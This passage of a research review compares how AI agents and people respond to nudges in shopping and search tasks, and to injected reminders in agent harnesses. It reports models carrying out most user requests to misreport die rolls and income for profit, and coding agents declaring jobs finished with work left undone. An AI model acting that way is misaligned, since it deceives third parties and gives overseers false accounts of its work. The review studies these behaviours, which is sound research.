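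Four models each earned 179.54 points with the recommendation, because they accepted it every time in the same rounds and never paid to open a cell. Their lead over people was not statistically significant, but accepting every offer was clearly a good strategy, especially for models that searched badly. GPT-4o Mini often opened entire rows or columns, and without the offer it earned 143 points, less than a blind pick would have earned. With the offer it earned 37 points more.

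Cherep and colleagues warn that earnings like these can hide indiscriminate compliance. Claude 3 Haiku took the useful recommendation 100% of the time and the random suggestion 99% of the time, which is evidence that it wasn't judging whether the recommendation was worth taking. GPT-4o distinguished between them more, at 100% and 64%, but not enough to protect its earnings.

With early suggestions, all eight models in the preprint earned between 137 and 159 points, significantly less than the 172 people earned. The nudge did not cause all of that gap, because six of the eight had already earned less than people in rounds without a suggestion, when they opened too many cells or too few. GPT-4o shows the harm most clearly because it had matched people until the suggestions appeared. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also been close to people, lost at least 4 points.

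Similar earnings can also come from very different play. Unless it had seen examples of human rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro at first declined every recommended basket, but usually chose it after searching. It ended up with the recommended basket about as often as people did, and earned 175.6 points to their 174.9. Judging it by its final choices alone would miss this difference in play, and its initial refusals alone would make it seem immune to the offer. Manuel Cherep, the lead author, told Dolan that such differences in strategy were the most surprising result and were often larger than the differences in earnings.

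### Prompts, examples and longer reasoning

The researchers tried prompting the model to reason step by step before acting and, separately, giving it records of twelve rounds played by people. Neither reliably removed the extra sensitivity to nudges. The examples did make some models search more like people, and GPT-4o in particular opened closer to the number of cells that people did. In the default experiment, people refused half of the offers in the examples, but most models still accepted more often than people did.

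Newer models that produce long intermediate reasoning responded more like people. At their normal settings, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were statistically indistinguishable from people on all three nudges. A few hundred rounds can miss a modest difference, so their behavior may still differ from people's. These models were still quite susceptible to nudges, since people themselves moved by 37 points in the default experiment.

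To test whether reasoning itself was responsible, Cherep and colleagues varied how much three models could reason. With the least reasoning, GPT-5 took the recommended basket in 99% of rounds, like the older models. At the medium setting, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took it somewhat less often than people. GPT-5 accepted 64% of early suggestions at its minimal setting and 60% at the low one, both significantly more than people did. It came closer to people only at medium. Comparing one model under different settings gives better evidence for an effect of reasoning than comparing old and new models, which differ in many other ways.

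The discount had less consistent effects. When the discounted row was a poor guide, all three models opened it first more often than people did at every setting, but the difference was significant for only two combinations of model and setting. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to open that row first and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely. Halimeh and colleagues found a similar split in their online grocery, where more reasoning made agents less likely to keep a preselected product but more likely to buy the one with a satisfaction label.

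Reasoning is also expensive. Even at the low setting, GPT-5 produced roughly 200 to 500 tokens (word fragments, which providers charge for) at each step, and a round in the default experiment took up to 12 steps. In rounds with a recommended basket, the low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one, and the medium setting over 100 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when there was an offer as when there wasn't, even though accepting it would have ended the round immediately.

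Whether the extra reasoning is worthwhile depends on the nudge. With the recommended basket, it led models to turn down an offer that was usually good, and nearly all models earned 175 to 179 points regardless. With random suggestions, it made a difference. Only o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned as much as people, who averaged 171 to 174 points, while most of the other models earned 137 to 166.

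## Do defaults, social labels and extra steps steer agents on web pages?

Preselected products and customer-satisfaction labels steer most agents strongly, far more than they steer people, when the page offers little else to choose by. Labels usually matter less when products also differ in price and rating, and in one large experiment with such differences, about half of the models responded to labels no more than people did. These experiments provide much less evidence about extra steps, because none of them made an option harder to reach.

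### Agents and people in the same grocery

Halimeh and colleagues sent 3,600 agents through the online grocery described earlier, 600 on each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent made six choices, for a total of 21,600. Half the agents had reasoning switched off, and the other half had it set to high. As before, a share of 50% would mean the nudge had no effect.

Agents kept the preselected product in 92% of choices with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. They bought the product with the satisfaction label in 96% of choices with reasoning off and 98% with high reasoning. These are estimates for a typical agent. Plain averages over all agents would be a few points lower, roughly 88% and 81% for the preselected product.

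The shop copies one that Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues built for people in *Who can be nudged?*. In that study, 1,561 German adults, paid half a euro each, imagined that friends were coming to dinner and six products were missing. Some participants found one product in each pair already selected. Others saw one marked as having the highest recommendation rate among customers. The study had no neutral page, so the comparison is again with 50%.

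The results for people appear as log odds, which convert to these shares:

| | Preselected product | Labelled product | Both nudges on one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| People, second experiment | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Agents, reasoning off | 92% | 96% | not tested |
| Agents, high reasoning | 86% | 98% | not tested |

The default raised the rate of choosing the target by about 12 percentage points in people and about 40 in agents. The human effect was close to the 14 points predicted from the pooled human studies for a comparison with a neutral page. The default multiplied people's odds of choosing the target by about 1.6 and agents' odds by 8.7. Even when both nudges were on the same product, people followed them less often than agents followed either one.

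Much of this gap may come from differences in the information people and agents had when choosing. Ingendahl and colleagues had chosen products that people liked about equally on average, but someone who dislikes one brand of coffee will still avoid it. The agents were shopping for a user who had stated no tastes, and the page gave them only a picture and a short description of each product. With so little information, a label about satisfied customers is a sensible tiebreaker. Following either nudge did the user no measurable harm, so a share of 98% doesn't show that the agents shopped badly. The label's wording also differed a little between the two studies, and the people were making hypothetical purchases in German.

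### What the reasoning setting changes

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the estimated shares that took the target product:

| Model | Default, reasoning off | Default, high reasoning | Label, reasoning off | Label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
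| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99.3% | 97% | 99.7% |

With high reasoning, preselecting a product had no measurable effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the model still bought nearly every product that carried the social label. GPT-5.4 also kept fewer defaults, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept slightly fewer, and the other three models hardly changed how often they kept them. The stronger response to labels comes mainly from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 responded slightly less. The overall finding that reasoning weakens defaults and strengthens social labels is therefore an average across models, and no single model clearly shows both effects.

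Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 also had the largest differences between runs. That would happen if these models tended to buy the same products whichever ones the page favored. They would score high when the nudge favored those products and low when it didn't. A model with a consistent preference has a product to choose in place of the default, and reasoning may help it act on that preference. Halimeh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

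They tested the reasoning setting by asking each model to count letters in real and invented words. Accuracy rose from 80% with reasoning off to 99% with high reasoning. However, the two Claude models got every answer right with reasoning off, because they usually spelled out the word in the visible reply, which the OpenAI models almost never did. Turning reasoning off therefore removes much more intermediate work from an OpenAI model than from a Claude model, and the Claude results in the table may be flat only because the setting changed little.

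In their second experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues told half of the participants that they would have to justify their choices in writing to a panel of experts. These participants spent an average of 181 seconds in the shop, compared with 148 for the others, but followed the nudges just as often. This doesn't contradict the result for models, because telling people they will have to justify their choices is a much milder intervention than switching on a model's reasoning.

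The decision models, which generate no text, are the extreme case. All three that Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested kept the preselected product in at least 97.5% of choices. The label's effect varied more, with Decision-1 choosing the labelled product 75% of the time, Jev 82% and d1 96%.

Kaltenpoth and colleagues stress that this order, the default ahead of the label, is the reverse of what agents with high reasoning showed. They connect it to the theory that people think in a fast and a slow mode. But agents with reasoning off also followed the label more than the default on average, so a lack of reasoning can't fully explain it. Among those agents, only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the default more. Both are small models, which suggests that size or training matters too. The instructions and browser software also differed slightly between the two studies.

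The result matters commercially because these models are cheap. A completed shopping run took about six seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent, which Kaltenpoth and colleagues put at 60 to 280 times less than the cost of a run with a language model. A company that switches to them to save money may get an agent that leaves nearly every pre-ticked box ticked.

### When price and ratings compete with a label

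Real products usually differ in ways that should matter to a shopper. Some of the researchers behind the basket game tested agents on such choices in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They used ABxLab, a program that intercepts a web page and edits it before the agent reads it, and ran 17 models more than 80,000 times in a simulated shop. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to add "the best product" to the cart. In two-thirds of the planned trials, one page had an extra line, such as "This product is a best seller!"

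In the main version, the two products differed by up to 10 points out of 100 in customer rating and by up to 50% in price. In a second version the ratings were equal, and in a third both ratings and prices were equal. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of ending up in the cart. All columns except the last come from the main version.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra line | Seen first | Extra line, equal price and rating |
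|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 13.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | not tested |

Most models behaved as if they checked the rating first, then the price and then the extra line. For o3, the effect of a lower price rose from 15 to 83 points when the ratings were equal. The effect of the extra line rose from 8 to 19 points when the ratings were equal, and to 48 when the prices were equal too. The researchers chose new product pairs for the matched versions, so the products may explain part of the change. The pattern still fits the grocery results, where agents had no prices or ratings to compare and followed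 the cue almost every time.

Which product had the advantage mattered more than how large the advantage was. In a follow-up with six models, making one product twice as expensive as the other shifted choices only modestly, and a small saving could be enough to change the decision.

Cherep and colleagues' figures for nudges don't support their conclusion that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. In the main version, the only one that people also took, the extra line had an effect of 9.9 points on people and a smaller effect on nine of the 17 models. The effects on models were much larger when prices and ratings were equal, but people didn't take that version.

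The human figures are also rough, because they come from 30 people who made 50 choices each. Neither the better rating nor the lower price had a statistically significant effect on their choices. They may have judged the products on other grounds, or clicked through carelessly. Cherep and colleagues average the four effects into one score. People score about 7 and the models between 13 and 31. But a shopper who picks the better-rated or cheaper of two similar products is hardly showing a bias, so a high score can reflect good judgment as well as suggestibility.

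An average over all ten extra lines also combines persuasion with ordinary information. The strongest line named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, and seems to account for most of the effect on people. The second strongest, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", changes what the buyer pays, so it isn't a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's definition. Free shipping isn't one either, and "Final sale" is a fact a careful buyer would want to know.

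### What a badge is worth in money

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a deal an agent would accept because a product had a badge. Each agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one product for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Each of three models saw about 4,000 of these pages.

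If an agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that rate to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9%. A warning that only a few items were left had no clear effect on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to buy the product.

To express the badge's effect as a price increase, you divide its effect on the log odds by the absolute effect of log price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash that is 1.897 / 2.190, or 0.866, and e raised to that power is 2.38. A seller with the badge could therefore charge 138% more and sell as often as it would without the badge. The same calculation gives 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 65% for GPT-4.1. An extra 0.1 stars in the rating was worth a price increase of between 28% and 67%.

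The larger figures are extrapolations, since most prices in the experiment stayed within about a third of the original. Even a fraction of 138% would be a real loss to the user, because the researchers assigned the badges at random, so they carried no information. On a real site, "Overall Pick" may reflect sales and returns, and some trust in it would be reasonable.

A smaller study had similar results. For an undergraduate thesis, *Nudging Our Future*, Shulman (2025) had OpenAI's Operator agent buy one of four pencils. A message about a pencil's popularity more than doubled the odds that the agent bought it, and in a later test led the agent to buy a more expensive pencil over a cheaper one with the same rating. A scarcity message had no significant effect when prices and ratings varied, but when the two best pencils tied on both, the agent bought the one with the message in 16 of 20 runs.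 Twenty runs is a small sample, but ABxLab also found that a weak cue determined the choice once the stronger ones were equal.

### Position on the page

Position had large effects on which products the models chose, even though Allouah and colleagues shuffled the page so that a product's position was unrelated to its quality. All three models they tested favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned toward the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 toward the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash toward the right-hand side. Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the same product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner.

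The effects persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so the screen layout isn't the main cause. With Claude Sonnet 4, the first product on the list had 7.5 times the last product's odds of being chosen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third product had the highest odds.

In ABxLab, order mattered most when other differences were removed. With equal ratings, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, usually in favor of the product they opened second. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which took the first product nearly every time whatever the prices, ratings or labels, so its near-zero score for nudges isn't a sign of good judgment. People favored the first product by 4 points, which could easily be chance.

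### What the user says, and which version is running

A stated preference can override a badge. When Allouah and colleagues added to the instructions that the user was price sensitive, the effect of "Overall Pick" fell to about zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and by almost 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ABxLab's agents responded similarly to short descriptions of the user. The extra line had almost no effect when the description mentioned a distrust of expert recommendations, but agents followed it nearly every time when the description mentioned a high regard for them. Cherep and colleagues compare these descriptions to switches because the stated preference tended to suppress everything else. An agent that considers only that the user is "on a tight budget" may buy a poor product to save very little.

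Telling an agent to disregard a cue works less reliably. An instruction to ignore position did not significantly change the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it reduced only some of them in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These findings can also go out of date quickly. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official one. The preview had slightly favored the bottom row, while the official version clearly favored the top. Several products gained or lost large shares of the agents' purchases, including a fitness watch that fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing on the page had changed except the shuffled order. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash then changed without getting a new name. Between early August and late September 2025, it began to favor the top row noticeably more, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed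 about the same. A shop or regulator that tests an agent may therefore have to repeat the test after every update.

### Extra steps and hidden options

Designers can also steer people by making an option tedious to reach, such as by putting the option to refuse behind a small link or adding pages to a cancellation form. Shulman lists this kind of obstruction among the five main types of manipulative design, but tested a shortcut instead. One of the four pencils had a "Buy Now" button, which let the agent order it directly from the product page. The button nearly tripled the odds of a purchase over 201 runs, and when the two best pencils tied, the agent bought the one with the button in 16 of 20 runs.

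Lower friction could explain this result, but the button also makes one product stand out. The agent was also instructed to "proceed efficiently through the website", so taking the shorter route was partly a matter of following instructions. The result comes from a single agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model.

The defaults in the grocery also involved a little friction, since an agent had to make an extra click to replace a preselected product. With reasoning off, agents made that click in only about one choice in ten. But the satisfaction label saved no clicks and steered agents even more than the defaults did on average, so a cue can have a large effect without saving effort.

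In ABxLab, agents could read only the part of the page on the screen and had to scroll for the rest. Most decided quickly and seldom looked further, so they might miss a fee or a condition near the bottom of a page. However, the experiment didn't vary where the information was, so it can't show how much having to scroll affects their decisions.

The results for labels and defaults are a poor guide to how agents handle obstruction. An agent can run out of steps on a long form, even though it doesn't get bored. ABxLab ended a run after ten actions, and Kaltenpoth and colleagues restarted any run that passed 60 actions, up to three times in all. Those limits are reasonable for comparing finished purchases. A study of obstructive design would have to count abandoned runs as results, because an agent that gives up halfway through a cancellation form leaves its user with the subscription.

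## Do injected reminders improve what agents do?

Reminders added by a harness improved agents' results in most of the few experiments that measured their effect, usually by 2 to 8 percentage points. The evidence is strongest for reminders that restate a specific, correct fact, and much weaker for general instructions to follow the rules. Text messages about vaccines raise vaccination rates by similar amounts, though they serve a different purpose.

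### Rules that stop having an effect

Bui describes a coding agent whose system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of its context, tells it to run the tests after every edit. The agent does this for the first few turns but stops after about 20 tool calls, when file contents and command outputs have accumulated, even though the instruction is still there. Other agents declared a job finished with half the to-do list unfinished, or gave up after a failed edit when their instructions said to retry. Bui saw such lapses consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls.

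*Remember When It Matters*, a study from Meta, calls this "behavioral state decay". The term covers findings as well as rules, whether or not they are still in the context. For example, an agent may see a command fail and later try nearly the same command again.

Bui's explanation is that the model's attention shifts toward recent messages as the conversation grows. That can't be the whole cause, because models also drop rules in short prompts. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, and added other tasks to the same prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the rule in 86% of cases with nothing added and in 67% with five arithmetic problems added. The whole prompt was only a few hundred words long, so other tasks can apparently make a model drop a rule even when the rule is close by.

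### How OpenDev times its reminders

After each round of the agent loop, the harness in Bui's coding agent, OpenDev, checks for eight events. One is the attempt to finish with to-do items still open, described earlier. Others include a failed tool call that the agent hasn't retried, five or more file reads in a row, and a second attempt at something the user has refused. For each event, the harness stores one or more named reminders as short text templates. When an event occurs, the harness fills in the details, checks how often it has already sent that reminder, and adds the message at the end of the context.

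Bui reports that agents recovered from errors substantially more often after six specific messages replaced a single generic "try again" message. For example, if an edit fails because the text to be replaced doesn't match the file, the agent now gets a message that the file has changed, with an instruction to reread it before retrying. This is more than a reminder because it includes a diagnosis the agent may not have made.

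The harness uses counters to limit how often it repeats a reminder. It sends the message about open to-do items at most twice per run, error-recovery messages at most three times per series of errors, and several others only once. Once a reminder reaches its limit, the harness accepts the agent's decision. Before Bui added these limits, some reminders fired in every round and the agent got stuck responding to them.

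The to-do reminder also makes stopping harder, because the harness rejects the agent's first attempt to finish and the agent has to try again to stop. If more agents complete their lists with this reminder, the rejection may contribute as much as the message.

OpenDev sends reminders in the user role because, in Bui's early experiments, they got "noticeably higher compliance rates" there than in the system role. Bui gives no figures for this. The design also isn't entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the paper Bui describes error-recovery messages as arriving in the system role. Bui also writes that OpenDev works "measurably better" with reminders, but doesn't give the measurement. These are useful observations from someone who built and debugged the system, but I wouldn't expect them to hold for every model.

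### A second model that keeps notes

Meta's researchers measured the effect of adding reminders. Before each step of the main agent's work, a memory agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received the task, the last eight messages and its own notes. The notes contained a private summary of progress, a list of facts such as requirements and file paths, and a record of what the main agent had tried and the results. The memory agent updated its notes, then decided whether to send a reminder. In its instructions, the researchers encouraged it to send one only when it was likely to affect the next action, and discouraged general advice.

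The team used two sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent jobs on a command line, such as debugging a program, and automatic tests check the result. The researchers left out 4 of its 89 tasks because of technical failures unrelated to the agents. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and another model plays the customer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed:

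| | Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Sonnet 4.5 with reminders | Opus 4.6 alone | Opus 4.6 with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 50 | 68.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 114 | 49.1% | 58.8% | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 114 | 55.3% | 57.9% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| τ²-Bench, all | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 68.7% |

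Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.8 on τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model, gained 2.4 and 2.5 points. On Terminal-Bench, those gains amount to seven more tasks for Sonnet and two more for Opus, and a gain of two tasks could easily be luck.

Sonnet's larger gain may come partly from the help of a stronger model, since Opus monitored its work and wrote the reminders. On τ²-Bench, Opus alone did better than Sonnet with Opus's reminders, so someone who can afford to call Opus at every step might use Opus as the main agent instead. On Terminal-Bench, however, Sonnet with reminders completed two more tasks than Opus alone. When Opus was both the main agent and the memory agent, the reminders didn't come from a stronger model, so the gain of about 2.5 points is a better estimate of what the reminders themselves contribute, although the extra model calls may account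 for some of it.

The transcripts include some clear cases of a reminder bringing a fact back to the agent's attention. In one airline conversation, the customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed a regular member. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on the claim. With reminders, the memory agent told the agent to rely on the verified records. Helpful reminders often came just before the agent changed something, such as a booking.

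Other messages did more than remind the main agent. In a Terminal-Bench task about finding IP addresses in a log file, the memory agent pointed out, as a code reviewer would, that the main agent's search pattern broke one of the task's requirements and missed some valid addresses.

### Notes, silence and who writes the reminders

The researchers then changed parts of the system, using Sonnet on τ²-Bench. They also tried Mem0, a general memory tool that stores facts and looks them up by search. They averaged the results in two ways, counting either each domain or each conversation equally:

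| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average by domain | Average by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Notes, selective reminders | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| Notes, reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| All notes shown at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 58.6% |
| Reminders without notes | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
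| Mem0 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 62.1% | 60.8% |

Selective reminders led when each domain counted equally, and constant reminders led slightly, 61.5% to 61.2%, when each conversation did. The second gap is a single conversation out of 278. The first depends on the airline domain, where agents succeeded in three more conversations with selective reminders than with constant ones. There were only 50 airline conversations, so each counts more than twice as much in the domain average as a retail or telecom conversation.

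The full system's retail score also differs between the main results (58.8%) and this experiment (57.0%), a gap of two conversations. With the higher score, selective reminders would lead on both averages. So the experiment doesn't settle whether the memory agent should sometimes stay silent.

The evidence for keeping notes is also mixed. Without notes, reminders lowered the airline score from 68% to 62% but produced the best telecom score in the table. Across all 278 conversations, this version succeeded in one fewer than the full system. Showing the main agent every note at every step gave the smallest improvement, with seven fewer successes than selective reminders. This fits the researchers' view that the agent needs the relevant note picked out for it, though seven conversations is a small margin.

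All five versions scored 3.6 to 6.5 points higher overall than no reminders. That is encouraging, but all five were compared with the same baseline, so a baseline run that scored low by chance would make them all look good.

The effect of reminders also depends on which model writes them. When the researchers used Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, to write the reminders, the main agent's average score on a different set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 without reminders to 0.693, and the number of tasks it solved fell from 56 to 54. A drop of two tasks is weak evidence of harm, but the untrained model's reminders clearly brought no benefit. After training, the same model's reminders helped slightly.

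### Exact facts and general instructions

Meta's team didn't compare its reminders with uninformative messages of the same length, so its results can't separate the effect of a reminder's content from the effect of adding any text. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) made that comparison with a very simple task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, received records one at a time and had to number its answers. Without injected messages, it never lost count in 8,000 steps.

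Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. In another 20 runs, a line with the correct count followed each irrelevant block, and the model never lost count. When a neutral line of the same length replaced the line with the count, the model lost count in 19 runs, so the extra text alone did not help. The two lines also differed in wording, so the number may not explain all of the improvement.

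A further test suggests how the reminder works. Serval changed one of the model's earlier answers so that its count was 10 too high. Without the reminder, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a line with the correct count preceded each later record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The model was apparently adding one to the most recent number in its context, and the reminder made that number the correct count.

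Serval's software always had the correct count, which a real harness often won't. OpenDev can reliably check whether a to-do item is still open because it maintains the list. Meta's memory agent has to infer which facts are true and still relevant, and it sometimes presented a guess with too much confidence.

Repeating all the rules was much less successful. The model also had to flag any record it had seen before. When Serval restated the full rules before every record, the model made mistakes at this within the first 25 steps of every run. Without the repetition, it made none in those steps. This was a small side test, with eight runs on one computer and four on another.

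Mittal found higher compliance with a general reminder, but the prompt containing it also gave the models less to do. This prompt put the formatting rule under a prominent heading and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." It left out the writing task that originally came with the rule, such as an essay. Compliance was between 90% and 100%, compared with 67% to 88% for the ordinary prompts with added work. The missing writing task may be why the models often followed the rule better than they had with no added work at all.

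A later test measured the effect of the final sentence alone, in prompts with one to five rules. Adding the sentence raised the share of answers that followed every rule by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect varied widely between combinations of rules and tasks, and in some combinations the sentence made results worse. Each combination had only ten prompts, so much of that variation may be noise.

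Reminders tied to particular events had an effect of about the same size in real coding work. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules and a judging model to check each tool result. If the result showed a specific problem, such as a failed search or an edit that was spreading beyond the task, the harness added a reminder for the next action only. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, solved 36.6% of tasks without these reminders and 39.2% with them, averaged over three benchmarks. On a separate set of 200 tasks, the model corrected or avoided the error after only 45.8% of reminders, which limits how much they can help.

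### Text messages about vaccines

The largest human trials of reminders are "megastudies", which test many messages at once on the same population. *A guide to megastudies* describes one run with Walmart's pharmacies in the fall of 2020. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 700,000 patients to receive either no message or one of 22 kinds of text message encouraging a flu shot. Every kind of message increased vaccinations over the next three months. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, the most effective approaches included telling patients that a shot was "waiting" for them and sending more than one reminder.

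Two smaller trials found larger gains than the 2.5 percentage points that reminders and planning prompts averaged in the US government trials. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports that Dai and colleagues found text reminders raised COVID-19 vaccination by 3.57 points among patients of UCLA's health system. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* reports a trial of 2,000 people who had not yet complied with a health system's COVID-19 vaccination policy, half of whom received text reminders and a reserved dose. Two weeks later, 36.3% of this group had complied, compared with 31.8% of the others. The adjusted difference was 4.9 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 9.1, and some of it may be due to the reservation.

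The wording of a reminder seems to matter less than getting one at all. Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*, texted some of 11,188 patients that a flu shot was "reserved for you". More of these patients got vaccinated than of those who received no text, but their vaccination rate did not differ significantly from that of patients told that shots were available. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* covers more than 3.66 million CVS pharmacy customers. Seven different reminders for a COVID-19 booster had only slightly different effects, and offering a free ride to the pharmacy added no measurable benefit to two ordinary texts.

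That makes sense if the text mainly reminds people of something they already intend to do. Many patients know about the vaccine and are willing to get it, but they are busy when they could make an appointment, so almost any message that mentions the shot can prompt them. An agent is already working on its task, and the harness usually repeats the goal at every step. It tends to lack a particular fact when it makes a decision, such as the customer's real status or the correct count, and a vaguer message won't supply that fact. OpenDev's message about open to-do items is closer to the vaccine reminders, because it gets the agent to resume work it was about to abandon.

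Converted to standard deviations (d), the vaccination-policy trial's effect is about 0.11, Opus's gain on τ²-Bench is 0.06, and Sonnet's gain on Terminal-Bench is 0.19. These numbers don't show whether agents or people respond more readily to reminders. The vaccine trials measured vaccination, the action the texts were meant to prompt. The agent benchmarks measure finished tasks, and an agent can follow a reminder and still fail the task. The agents could also get a new reminder before every step, whereas the patients got a few texts at most.

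## Do reminders of rules make people or agents more honest?

Two well-known reminders that seemed to make people more honest had no measurable effect when researchers repeated the experiments. General ethical reminders also had little effect on most of the language models in a die-rolling task. Explicit prohibitions reduced cheating much more, from 92% to 1% in one case, but they are orders rather than nudges, and they often failed after an agent saw another agent's cheating accepted.

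### Two findings about people that did not hold

In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that thinking about morality reduced cheating. People in their experiment first recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then worked on number puzzles called matrices and could benefit from exaggerating how many they had solved. Those who had recalled the commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books (d = 0.48).

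*Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined replications of this experiment by many laboratories that followed the same plan. The main analysis included 19 replications with 4,674 people. On average, people who had recalled the commandments reported solving 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books. The confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.31, so recalling the commandments is unlikely to have reduced the number reported by even a tenth of a puzzle.

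In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) found that people reported more honestly when they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. This is a nudge in the strict sense because it only moves the signature line. Various government agencies adopted it.

Eight years later, all five original authors co-wrote *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). It reports five variations on the experiment, with 4,559 people, that found no effect. A direct repeat of one of the original laboratory studies also found no effect.

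In 2021, the bloggers at Data Colada concluded that the paper's field experiment at a car insurance company contained fabricated data. In a statement quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, one of the authors wrote that the analysis had "completely convinced" him. Three of the authors asked the journal to retract the paper. The retraction notice is dated September 13, 2021, according to Mazar's note on the website Many Co-Authors. In *Clusterfake*, the bloggers later challenged the paper's first laboratory study too.

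Other reminders may still work despite these failures. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, cite a large study in which an honesty oath's effect on people depended on what it said. They therefore expected that reminders to language models would work better if they mentioned the particular form of dishonesty.

### Reporting a die roll for someone else

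Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them. Each person earned one cent for every point the agent reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and ten sixes paid 60. Some asked for honest reports, while others asked the agent to report a six every time.

Without a reminder, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. People in the agent's role carried out about 40%, although they could earn a bonus for doing what the request's writer wanted.

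In a second task, the agent declared someone's income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, and people with about 25%, but both declared the full income in 35% of cases. Most people who didn't declare the full income declared part of it, which the models rarely did.

The researchers then tested three reminders on the models. The general one read "Remember that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity". The specific one called inaccurate reporting of the die roll "a form of dishonesty". The third, a prohibition, read "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". Each appeared either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message, which made six combinations.

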